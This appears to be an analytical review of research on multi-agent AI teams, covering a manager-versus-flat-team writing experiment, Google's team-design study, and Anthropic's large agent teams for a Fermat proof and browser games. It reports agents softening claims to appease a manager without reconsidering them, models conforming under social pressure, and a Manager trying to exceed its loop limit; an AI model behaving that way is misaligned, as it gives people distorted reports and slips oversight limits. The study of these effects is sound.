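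For each laptop, the researchers chose a model for each role at random from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3, and used the same assignment in both teams. The workers' prompts, tools and data were also identical.

The teams differed in three ways, although Agachan and colleagues describe the manager's authority as the only difference. The hierarchical Manager also read the team's whole record instead of just the latest output. More importantly, the flat team stopped as soon as the Critic finished, so its Writer never revised anything. The experiment therefore can't show whether an order from a manager does more harm than the same criticism from a colleague.

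### Scores and costs

The same five models rated every report from 1 to 5 on six qualities, writing an analysis before each score. In the table, d is the average difference between paired reports divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A positive d favours the flat team.

| Measure | Flat team | Manager can reject | d | p |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Structure | 4.62 | 4.64 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
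| Coherence | 4.56 | 4.47 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Conciseness | 4.18 | 3.98 | 0.44 | 0.007 |
| **Writing clarity** (average of the above) | 4.45 | 4.36 | 0.34 | 0.030 |
| Actionability | 5.00 | 4.98 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Root-cause analysis | 4.45 | 4.31 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Strategic depth | 4.70 | 4.56 | 0.48 | 0.003 |
| **Utility** (average of the three above) | 4.72 | 4.62 | 0.42 | 0.009 |

Letting the manager reject work did not improve structure or coherence, and it reduced conciseness. It also increased token use by 51.5% and running time by 34%.

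The average utility and clarity scores each differ by only about 0.09 points. The utility result is more reliable, because all five judges favoured the flat team and the difference stayed significant whichever judge the researchers left out. The clarity difference lost significance when they left out any one of three judges. High scores also left little room for improvement, especially in structure, where more than 80% of the reports in each group scored at least 4.5.

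### What the Writer changed after a rejection

In one run, the Writer produced three drafts. Its use of hedging words, such as "may" and "could", quadrupled while the length barely changed:

| Draft | Words | Hedging words |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | 823 | 2 |
| 2 | 832 | 7 |
| 3 | 851 | 8 |

This is an extreme case of a common pattern. In the 31 runs with a second draft, hedging words rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per thousand, and the report grew by 38 words on average. The typical revision kept 88% of the earlier draft's wording in the same order, and none was a substantial rewrite. The hierarchical team's first drafts were indistinguishable from the flat team's reports in hedging and length, so the difference in hedging appeared only after the Writer had to revise.

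In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), models reviewed a paragraph from a research paper and then revised it to address their own criticisms. One revision changed the claim that a network "has better stability properties" to "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties". After one round, three recent GPT models had retracted 11% to 25% of the original claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. Models can therefore retract claims under criticism even when no manager orders them to.

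### Whether revision lowered the scores

The Manager sent work back in 32 of the 43 runs. In those pairs, the flat team's reports scored about 0.14 points higher on clarity and 0.16 higher on utility than the hierarchical team's. In the other 11, the hierarchical team's reports scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

Part of this contrast may arise because the Manager sent back weaker drafts. But that selection can't easily explain the gap between the two teams' averages over all 43 products. If revision had been harmless, the better drafts the Manager accepted would have balanced the weaker ones, and the averages would have been about the same.

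Agachan and colleagues also report that clarity fell by 0.14 points with each loop, meaning each time the Manager sent work back to any agent. This figure is a poor estimate of what a revision costs:

- It falls by about half without three runs in which the Manager tried to exceed its limit. In one of these, the software added 576 words of the Analyst's notes to the Writer's finished report of 923 words.
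- In 15 of the 17 runs with two loops, the Writer revised only once. The other loop usually went to the Critic for a second review.

The judges scored only the final reports, so the decline in quality between drafts is an inference. Scoring the first draft and final report from the same run would be a simple way to test this. The hierarchical team's final reports averaged six hedging words and the flat team's averaged four, in reports of about 1,040 words. Two extra hedging words are unlikely to have lowered the scores by themselves, although they may reflect a broader loss of commitment.

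### Compliance without a change of belief

Agachan and colleagues suggest that the Writer treats criticism it cannot verify as a social cue. It complies by softening its claims and adding qualifications, but does not reconsider the analysis behind them. The Writer faced no penalty for leaving the draft alone, which supports part of this explanation.

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people follow others because the others might be right, from normative conformity, in which people want to fit in. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested six models on a vote about whether to display apples or bananas in a meeting room. The prompt gave the model a preference and said that the colleagues it had asked preferred the other fruit. Four models sided with their colleagues more often when the vote was public than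 when it was secret, although making the vote public gives no evidence about which fruit is better. Five did so more often when the vote would count in a performance review.

Confidence does not always keep a model from giving in to pressure. In *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026), one model gave in to aggressive group pressure more than 60% of the time even when it was almost certain of its own answer. It was less susceptible to a single authority, so the result may overstate how often an agent would give in to one manager.

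These studies make the proposed mechanism plausible, but the drafts can't confirm it. A Writer that had become less confident in its claims would also keep most of the text and add "may" in a few places. That could even be the right response for a Writer with no further evidence, since the Critic's checking tool labelled a claim "unverified" if it did not closely resemble anything in the source material. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that their word count cannot distinguish honest uncertainty from evasion.

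Liao and colleagues came closer to making this distinction by having two doctoral students check revisions against the full papers. Of 60 added qualifications, both students judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. Retractions were more often warranted. Of 18 changes that both students considered retractions, both judged 13 warranted and one unnecessary. Revision under criticism can therefore correct overstatements but also add redundant qualifications.

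Another possibility is that models are poor at revising. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that one round of revision added almost no information or lost some, and that further rounds did not help. This happened without a manager, and also when the model revised its answer after seeing another model's response. The study recommends using the computation for independent attempts or external checks instead.

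### Why organisation theory predicted a benefit

The classical argument for hierarchy is that a leader helps a group settle on one course of action. In *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation*, Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam (2023) use a simulation to show that a leader can do this even without knowing more than anyone else.

In their main simulations, seven agents repeatedly choose among seven options of unknown value. An agent that chooses option k receives

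π<sub>k</sub> = v<sub>k</sub>[1 − χ(1 − F<sub>k</sub>)],

where v<sub>k</sub> is the option's value, F<sub>k</sub> is the share of the other agents that chose it, and χ is the importance of coordination. If χ = 1, an option worth 0.8 pays 0.8 when everyone chooses it, while the best option, worth 1, pays nothing to an agent that chooses it alone.

Agents learn from their own payoffs and from one another's beliefs. Suppose one agent rates two options 0.9 and 0.1, and another rates them 0.1 and 0.9. If each gives equal weight to its own view and the other's, both end up rating the options 0.5 and 0.5. They now agree but have no preference, so they keep switching between options. If the first agent is instead a leader that ignores the other's view, it keeps choosing the first option. Each time the follower chooses that option too, the payoff strengthens its belief in it.

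When coordination mattered, teams with a leader earned the most over the first 50 rounds. But they often settled on a good option before anyone had found the best one, and agents that did not influence one another tended to overtake them in the long run. When coordination did not matter, flat teams did best.

Agachan and colleagues predicted from this theory that authority would make the reports clearer, but it did not. They also expected authority to reduce utility, because a team that converges too early may settle for a shallow analysis. The scores fit this second prediction, but the experiment did not measure which alternatives the agents considered or when they stopped looking.

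The failed prediction is only weak evidence against the theory. Koçak and colleagues modelled influence over beliefs and deliberately left out decision rights such as the power to reject work. In their model, the leader helps by holding a steady view that others can learn from. In the experiment, the Manager mostly told workers what to fix, and there was little to coordinate because one Writer produced the whole report.

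### Judges with similar tastes and a task without a right answer

The judges may have penalised a style that people would accept, and averaging the scores of five judges does not remove a bias they share. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the models it tested, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty.

More recent AI reviewers can have the opposite preference. When Liao and colleagues deleted only the unsupported qualifications from revised paragraphs, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10. The disagreement may be due to the scoring instructions, since Liao and colleagues asked whether claims matched the evidence, which rewards caution. Agachan and colleagues asked for "zero filler words" and explicit links between product flaws and business results.

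Human judgments of the reports are inconclusive. Two people compared the flat and hierarchical teams' reports for 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written each report. Excluding ties, they chose the flat team's report in 21 of 39 decisions, which is close to chance. One preferred it in 14 of 20 cases and the other in 7 of 19. In Liao and colleagues' study, four doctoral students found the paragraphs with more qualifications harder to read, but those paragraphs also differed in other ways.

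The paper's broader conclusion is that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work and hurts when it can only give an opinion. The experiment tested only the second part of that conclusion. The only verifiable component was the laptops' specifications, and a corrected check found that 85 of the 86 reports stated all of them correctly, so a manager had almost no errors to fix there.

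Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, gave one model, the worker, 100 olympiad mathematics problems and varied the model that reviewed its answers. A reviewer from a different model family raised accuracy from 52% to 64%. It rejected 28 answers, and the worker corrected 12 of them without changing any correct answer to a wrong one. When the worker's own model was the reviewer, it rejected 18 correct answers. The worker kept 15 of them and changed the other three to wrong answers. Workers therefore do not always comply with a rejection, and ignoring a mistaken one can preserve a correct answer.

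The experiment also shows little about how a manager's mistakes affect the team, because the researchers planted no error in the Manager's view and did not score its orders for accuracy. A useful follow-up would give the Manager a valid objection in half the runs and a false one in the other half. If the Writer softened its claims equally in both, that would be much stronger evidence that it complies without judging whether the objection is valid.

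### Follow-up experiments

Agachan and colleagues propose varying what triggers a revision, for example a failed check in some runs and the Manager's opinion in others, and comparing a single review with negotiation between peers. These comparisons would separate the effect of authority from the effect of revision, which their design combines. No direct test appears to have been published by early December 2026. Tanveer's experiment comes close because it varies only the reviewer, but all its reviewers gave opinions and none ran an external check.

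They also suggest giving the worker a lasting stake in the outcome, such as a penalty for ignoring orders. The performance review in Bito and colleagues' experiment, a simple version of this, made most models more compliant. The experiment did not test whether such pressure also improves the work.

Finally, they propose looking for deference in the Writer's internal activity instead of its wording. In an early attempt with Llama 3.1 70B, Bito and colleagues compared how the model's activations changed when the vote became public with how they changed when its colleagues had better information. Up to about layer 25, the two changes pointed in different directions, which suggests that the model processes social pressure and new information differently. The analysis is preliminary and covers one model choosing between two fruits, so it is far from a usable test of whether a Writer agrees with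 its Manager.

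## Google's comparison of five team designs

A lead that checks its workers' output can catch their mistakes, but dividing and checking the work takes effort that a single agent could spend on the task itself. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares teams with and without a lead on six benchmarks. Compared with a single agent, teams with a lead solved 80.8% more tasks on financial questions that divide easily, but half as many on a planning task whose steps depend on one another.

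### The designs and their costs

The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The latest version of the study covers 260 configurations (combinations of model, team design and benchmark), up from 180 in the first version.

| Design | How it works | Average turns per task |
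| :- | :- | :- |
| Single agent | One agent does all the work in one context window | 7.2 |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | Three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer, with no agent in charge | 26.1 |
| Centralized | A lead directs three workers for up to five rounds, checks their output and combines it | 27.7 |
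| Hybrid | A lead directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages directly | 44.3 |

A turn is one step of reasoning and its response. Overhead is the number of extra turns a team takes, relative to a single agent:

O = (T<sub>team</sub> − T<sub>single</sub>) / T<sub>single</sub>.

Compared with a single agent, independent teams use 58% more turns, decentralized teams 263% more, centralized teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. Multiplying turns by the reported messages per turn gives about 11 messages per task in each of the three designs whose agents communicate, so hybrid teams take more turns than the other two without exchanging more messages.

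Some of the teams' gains may have come from extra computation. Kim and colleagues say that they ruled this out by giving every design the same tools and the same total reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, but their published settings cast doubt on the equal budget. A single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three workers under a lead could take a total of 45 (three each in up to five rounds). Single agents also had about three times as many successes per token as centralized teams, even though both solved about the same share of tasks, so the teams must have used more tokens.

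### Where teams gained and lost

The table shows the share of tasks that single agents solved and the relative change in that share with each kind of team. For example, the 81% increase in financial analysis means that the share rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Independent |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
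| Web research | 31.8% | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Software bugs | 52.2% | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | −6% | +2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −42% | −70% |

Hybrid teams gained 73% in financial analysis and lost 39% in planning, the smallest loss of any team on that benchmark. Averaged over all six benchmarks, single agents solved 45.5% of tasks, decentralized teams 46.1% and centralized teams 43.9%, so using a lead and workers for every task would not have improved results overall.

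In financial analysis, workers could study news, company filings and business effects at the same time, while a single agent went through its sources one at a time and covered too few.

An example from the planning benchmark shows how a lead can create unnecessary work. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the six blocks and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory. The mistake was in the plan, so checking the workers' output could not have corrected it. The lead may have had little choice, though, because the design gave it workers to use.

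*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) illustrates the overhead of such handoffs with a hypothetical bug fix. A single agent interprets a failing test, finds the cause and writes the patch, using 100 tokens for each step. If three agents do one step each, each of the two handoffs adds 25 tokens for the message and 20 for working out the missing context, which raises the total from 300 tokens to 390. A handoff is worthwhile only if the next agent has information or abilities that the previous one lacked.

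### What the 17.2-fold figure measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. They also report that independent teams increase errors by only 4.6%, but that figure comes from a different measure.

Let E be an error rate. Task-level amplification divides the share of tasks a team fails by the share a single agent fails:

A<sub>task</sub> = E<sub>team</sub> / E<sub>single</sub>.

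Absorption is the proportion of errors that a team removes:

Absorb = (E<sub>single</sub> − E<sub>team</sub>) / E<sub>single</sub>.

Kim and colleagues calculate absorption from the rate of factual errors instead of the rate of failed tasks. The 4.6% is a negative absorption, meaning that independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent.

The figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure trace-level amplification, which the paper defines as the extra computation caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs.

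| Measure | Independent | Centralized |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Trace-level amplification | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Task-level amplification, from average success rates | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Factual errors compared with a single agent | 4.6% more | 22.7% fewer (average of all designs with checking) |

The amplification figure of 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on the four original benchmarks, so even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. Yet *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), Google's summary of the first version, describes amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. Readers could easily conclude that a lead agent prevents three-quarters of errors.

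The paper's newer definition is also hard to reconcile with its other results. Independent agents never communicate, their reported rate of coordination failures is zero, and they took only 58% more turns than a single agent, so it is unclear how coordination failures could have multiplied their work 17-fold. The section meant to explain the measure gives its values but no formula. The factual error rates are much better evidence of what a lead corrects.

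Kim and colleagues' regression also gives the amplification figures little support. When it controls for other features of the teams, amplification has no significant effect on success (p = 0.66), and they conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences better. However, the regression was unlikely to isolate such an effect because each design's amplification figure was the same across all models and benchmarks.

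### What the lead's checking achieved

Kim and colleagues attribute the reduction in errors to the lead, which cross-checks the workers' reasoning before combining their results. In decentralized teams, the agents challenge one another instead. In designs with some form of checking, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7%, and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where numbers are easier to verify. The effect varied by type of error.

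| Error | Baseline | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omission of earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Coordination failure | None | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Leads helped most with omissions, in which an agent overlooks something it needs for its current step. This may not conflict with RI-Bench, where committee chairs often dropped witnesses' limitations, because a final report that left out a limitation might not count as an omission here.

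In hybrid teams, by contrast, coordination failures rose to 12.4% and numerical errors to 26.4%, above the baseline. Letting workers under a lead also message each other directly seems to have created more opportunities for confusion than for correcting errors.

These comparisons are stronger evidence for checking than for having a lead. Decentralized teams achieved most of the same reductions without a lead. The independent teams were also an unusually weak baseline, because their final step only joined the outputs. A simple majority vote might have removed some of their errors, and it wouldn't have required a lead.

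Despite making fewer factual errors, centralized teams solved 46.3% of tasks on the four original benchmarks, while single agents solved 46.6%. Coordination apparently hurt performance about as much as checking helped.

### Errors that begin with the lead

None of these measures records which agent made a mistake, and Kim and colleagues did not plant errors in the lead's plan. Their explanation covers only workers' errors. A lead that misunderstands the task will check the workers' output against that misunderstanding, and if the workers followed its instructions, their results will seem to confirm it.

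This gap matters because false claims spread further from a lead than from a worker. Yu and colleagues found that errors in a shared input did far more damage than errors at one agent. To measure the lead's net effect, researchers could plant the same false premise in the lead's plan in some runs and in one worker's instructions in others. Centralized teams should do well when the premise is in a worker's instructions, but they might do worse than a single agent when it is in the lead's plan.

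On the web research benchmark, Kim and colleagues varied how capable the lead was by combining a strong and a weak model from each company.

| Strong and weak model | Both roles strong | Weak lead, strong workers | Strong lead, weak workers |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 43% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 37% | 23% | 18% |

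Replacing a strong lead with a weak one, while keeping the same workers, lowered accuracy by 13 points with OpenAI's models and 14 points with Google's. A weak lead can therefore waste the work of strong workers. The scores do not show whether the weak lead planned badly, misjudged the workers' reports or lost findings when it combined them.

Weak workers hurt performance slightly more than a weak lead did in all three model families, so Kim and colleagues suggest that the workers' ability matters more. The differences are only 2 to 5 points on about 100 questions, so they could be due to chance. Web research is also a poor test of a lead's value, because centralized teams gained almost nothing on it.

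The results for Claude are especially uncertain because the paper gives two different scores for the team with two strong roles, 43% in a table and 32% in a chart. The weaker lead improved the team's score by 31% if the chart is right, but made almost no difference if the table is.

### What detection rate the figures would imply

Banu's paper includes a simple model of a lead that checks its workers. Each of n workers makes an error with probability p, and the final answer is wrong if any error survives. The lead catches each error with probability d. Amplification is the team's probability of failure divided by p, the probability that one worker fails:

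A<sub>independent</sub> = [1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>] / p ≤ n

A<sub>centralized</sub> = [1 − (1 − p(1 − d))<sup>n</sup>] / p ≤ n(1 − d)

In Banu's example, three coding agents each make an error 10% of the time. Without a check, the combined result is wrong 27.1% of the time. A reviewer that catches half the errors reduces this to 14.3%.

When errors are rare, the ratio of the two amplification factors is close to 1 / (1 − d). With Google's figures, d = 1 − 4.4 / 17.2, so the lead would have to catch about 74% of errors.

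This reading is inconsistent with the model, in which amplification can never exceed the number of workers. Kim and colleagues' teams had three workers, but a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18, and even 4.4 is too high. Banu warns against treating the published figures as estimates of d or n, and uses them only to show that independent teams rank worse than centralized ones.

Estimates based on error rates are much lower. On the four original benchmarks, independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and centralized teams failed 53.7%. For three workers, the exact formulas give p = 28% and d = 20%. The designs with checking also made about 26% fewer factual errors than independent teams, which suggests a similar value of d.

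| Figures used | Implied detection rate |
| :- | :- |
| Trace-level amplification | 74% |
| Factual errors | 26% |
| Failed tasks | 20% |

The two lower rates are also rough, because they assume that workers err independently, that the lead is equally likely to catch any error, and that the two kinds of team differ only in the lead's checking. Workers that run on the same model probably share some mistakes, and the centralized teams took more than twice as many turns. The factual figure is also an average that includes teams with no lead.

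The model also leaves out the lead's own mistakes. If the lead in Banu's example misstates the task in 10% of runs and no later check catches this, the failure rate rises from 14.3% to 22.8%, which cancels most of the benefit of the review. Even if the lead caught every worker's error, the team would fail in 10% of runs.

### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a team's success from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and measures of coordination. According to this equation, adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks. The effect of more agents is proportional to

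0.040 − 0.236 P<sub>single</sub>,

where P<sub>single</sub> is the single agent's score in standardized units. The expression reaches zero at 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%.

Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding, but the coefficient of −0.236, which is the evidence for falling returns, is no longer significant once the analysis allows for similarities among results from the same benchmark (p = 0.105). The 0.040 figure is not significant even before that correction (p = 0.49), so the exact threshold is very uncertain. The result that remains significant in their strictest tests is that teams tend to do better on tasks that a single agent also does well on (p = 0.004).

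The individual scores on software bugs and command-line tasks still support the general idea. In all nine cases where a single agent solved at least 45% of tasks, the centralized team solved fewer. In the nine cases below 45%, the team did better in five, worse in two and the same in two. Chance could explain part of this pattern, because each score comes from only 20 tasks and a single agent with a lucky score will tend to look better than any team compared with it.

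The equation has only modest predictive power. It explains 37.3% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (R² = 0.373), down from 51.3% in the first version, which had four benchmarks. The detailed measures of coordination add very little, since an equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%.

The equation nevertheless picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. Both results are possible because picking the best design only requires ranking the designs correctly within a benchmark, while R² also depends on how hard each benchmark is. But the held-out configurations came from benchmarks used to fit the equation, and the first version reported the same 87% even though its equation fit the data much better.

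A test on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, was less encouraging. The equation predicted that hybrid teams would do best on web research, with 56% correct, but they scored 39% to 44%, and centralized or decentralized teams came first for all three models. Single agents scored 34% to 45% instead of the expected 52%, so teams helped these models more than the equation had predicted.

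### Whether larger teams must do worse

Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows with the number of agents n as

T = 2.72(n + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>,

which gives about 157 turns for ten agents. They conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little capacity to reason once a team has more than three or four members. Their own test of larger teams does not support such a firm limit, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

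A lead also has to fit what its workers send into its context window. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) expresses this limit as Nm ≤ W, where N is the number of agents, m is the length of each agent's report in tokens, and W is the size of the lead's context window in tokens. With a window of 200,000 tokens and reports of 4,000, a lead could read at most 50 reports at once, and only if the window held nothing else. Shorter reports would allow more workers but would leave out more evidence.

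Teams can avoid this bottleneck by doing without a lead. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents publish their findings in a shared store and no agent assigns work. On web research with a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the system kept improving as agents were added, up to 128. The paper attributes the falling returns in Google's study to agents that read without limit. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4% both with and without an additional agent that failed at every step. The failing agent published nothing, so the test does not show what would happen if it had published convincing falsehoods.

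### Developers' case for a single agent

In 2026 Anthropic advised developers to start with one agent and add more only when they have evidence that more agents will help. The company had seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems and then find that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

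The advice implies that developers who already have such a team should merge many of its roles back into one agent. Anthropic recommends that the agent that builds a feature also write its tests, because it already knows why it made each choice. Parts of a program that need constant back-and-forth also belong with one agent. Separate research questions can go to separate workers, which matches Google's results for financial analysis and planning.

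Merging roles removes the handoffs in which findings get lost, as well as the lead that can misinstruct its workers. It also removes a possible second opinion, which matters because an agent's own tests can miss what it overlooked. Anthropic therefore makes an exception for a separate verifier, which can test a finished product without knowing how the other agent built it. Anthropic adds that stronger leads are increasingly able to judge workers' output without a separate verifier.

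Anthropic recommends specialists for large sets of tools, while Google's equation predicts that teams lose more efficiency as the number of tools grows. Neither position has strong support. The effect in Google's equation is not statistically significant under the stricter analysis (p = 0.205), and on office tasks, which involved 16 tools, decentralized teams did slightly better than a single agent and centralized teams slightly worse. Anthropic also suggests letting a single agent search for tools as it needs them instead of loading every description at the start, which can cut token use by up to 85%.

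When extra agents do help, the gain can be small. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.8% higher on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, when it could create subagents than in its best single-agent runs. Multi-agent systems usually cost several times as much as a single agent, so that improvement would be worth paying for only when a correct answer is very valuable.

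## Anthropic's large agent teams: a proof that succeeded and games that failed

The teams in Google's main comparison had only three workers. Anthropic has run much larger teams. In November 2026 it reported that one lead and 999 helpers had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In August it had reported that teams of 10 to 80 agents, given 12 hours to build a browser game, produced only bad games. Putting one agent in charge made little difference to the games.

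### The September proof

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when the exponent n is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. Formalizing such a proof means rewriting every step in a language such as Lean. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts the result only if each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved.

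Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. In several earlier attempts that failed, the agents made some progress but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University, adds that they lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

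The effort succeeded after the agents moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia that keeps a shared graph of the project. The graph links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and the others could look up which unproved parts were ready to work on.

Prove2Me also stores each statement separately from its proof. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that when agents edit shared files, a change to one lemma forces Lean to recompile everything that depends on it, so changes in earlier large projects had to wait in a single queue. Because the statements are fixed in Prove2Me, an agent can build on a theorem before anyone has proved it.

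Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed the work, mostly set priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line goal.

### One lead and 999 helpers

For the November run, Anthropic took away both the platform and the researcher's direction. It gave the team 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem itself and 59 milestones. The team also received the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. As Martin describes it, the work was organised as follows:

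1. The lead had instructions to split the problem and assign the parts. The helpers had instructions to expect work from the lead and to check with it if a task was unclear.
2. Agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a Postgres database.
3. Each agent wrote proofs in its own sandbox, which had Lean and its main community library, Mathlib, but no internet access.
4. The agent checked a proof with Lean's tools and submitted it to the main branch of a shared Git repository.
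5. A grader checked the submission there.

Anthropic gave no other advice on how to organise the team or prove the theorem. During the run, the software sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going.

| | September proof | November proof |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Starting material | The goal, Mathlib and two public Lean projects | 60 statements, their definitions, 47 proved lemmas and Mathlib |
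| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph | Database and Git repository |
| Length | 13 million lines | About one-seventh of that |

The second proof took about a ninth of the time, but the speedup can't be attributed to the lead agent because the team also had a newer model, at least ten times as many agents and a head start from the first proof. Anthropic has no matching run without a lead to compare it with.

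The lead also can't have supervised anyone closely. The run lasted 1,722 minutes, which is less than two minutes per helper even if the lead did nothing else. The agents probably coordinated largely through the database, as the September team had through the graph. The team averaged about 70,000 output tokens per agent per hour, while the September team averaged at least three times as many, assuming that "dozens" means fewer than 100. Helpers may therefore have spent a lot of time waiting for builds or for work.

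Lean checked the proof, so there is no reason to doubt the result. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes only one successful run, listed among the achievements used to advertise its new model, so we can't tell from it how often such a team would fail.

### Twelve hours to build a game

In the August experiment, each team had to build a text-based, open-world fantasy game playable in a browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum and code repository. Anthropic varied the model, the size of the team and the prompt. The first prompt told the agents only to form teams and work together. The second specified the kinds of team, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

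With all three prompts, the games did not run at human speed, had inscrutable interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic concluded that its models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction.

The models did differ in how they worked together. Anthropic measured what share of pull requests (proposed code changes) the team merged into the main version, and how much code the agents shared. If an agent wrote a share p<sub>k</sub> of file k, its code-sharing score is

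Σ p<sub>k</sub>(1 − p<sub>k</sub>) / Σ p<sub>k</sub>.

An agent that wrote 80% of one file and 20% of another scores (0.16 + 0.16) / 1, or 0.32. An agent that shares no files scores 0.

| Model | Merged work | Code sharing |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Fell steeply as teams grew. With 80 agents, 876 pull requests, few of them closed | Agents worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
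| Opus 4.6 | Same pattern, with 980 pull requests | Same pattern |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little, because agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

Anthropic averaged these measures over the three prompts, so they don't show whether a CEO helped teams merge their work. The quality of the games is not a sensitive test either, because a modest benefit from a CEO would be easy to miss if every game is bad. The experiment does show that naming a CEO was not enough to produce a good game, and the results for Sonnet 5 suggest that better teamwork wasn't enough either.

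In an early version of the experiment, where all the agents started at once, 18 of 30 created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A lead could have prevented this kind of duplication by handing out different tasks. But if it ran on the same model as its workers, it would probably share their idea of what makes a good game.

### Whether the work divides

A formal statement specifies exactly what a helper has to deliver and what it may rely on. An agent can use the statement of Mazur's theorem without knowing how another agent proved it. Parts of a game are much harder to separate, because the combat, map and interface all have to suit one another, and a change to any of them can spoil the rest.

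Low code sharing is therefore not necessarily a bad sign. Agents on Prove2Me also worked in separate files, and the proof succeeded because the statements already specified how the files fit together. The game teams had to work out such specifications themselves.

A project that kept the same team but changed how it divided the work gives better evidence on this point. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running on Opus 4.6, with no lead, wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file, which stopped two agents from taking the same task.

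This worked well while hundreds of independent tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different test. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was a single large task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler, to locate faults. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault lay in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and further tests could narrow it down. The agents could then go back to fixing different bugs. The team eventually produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux, and it did not need a lead to do so, though it did need a person to provide a better way to locate faults.

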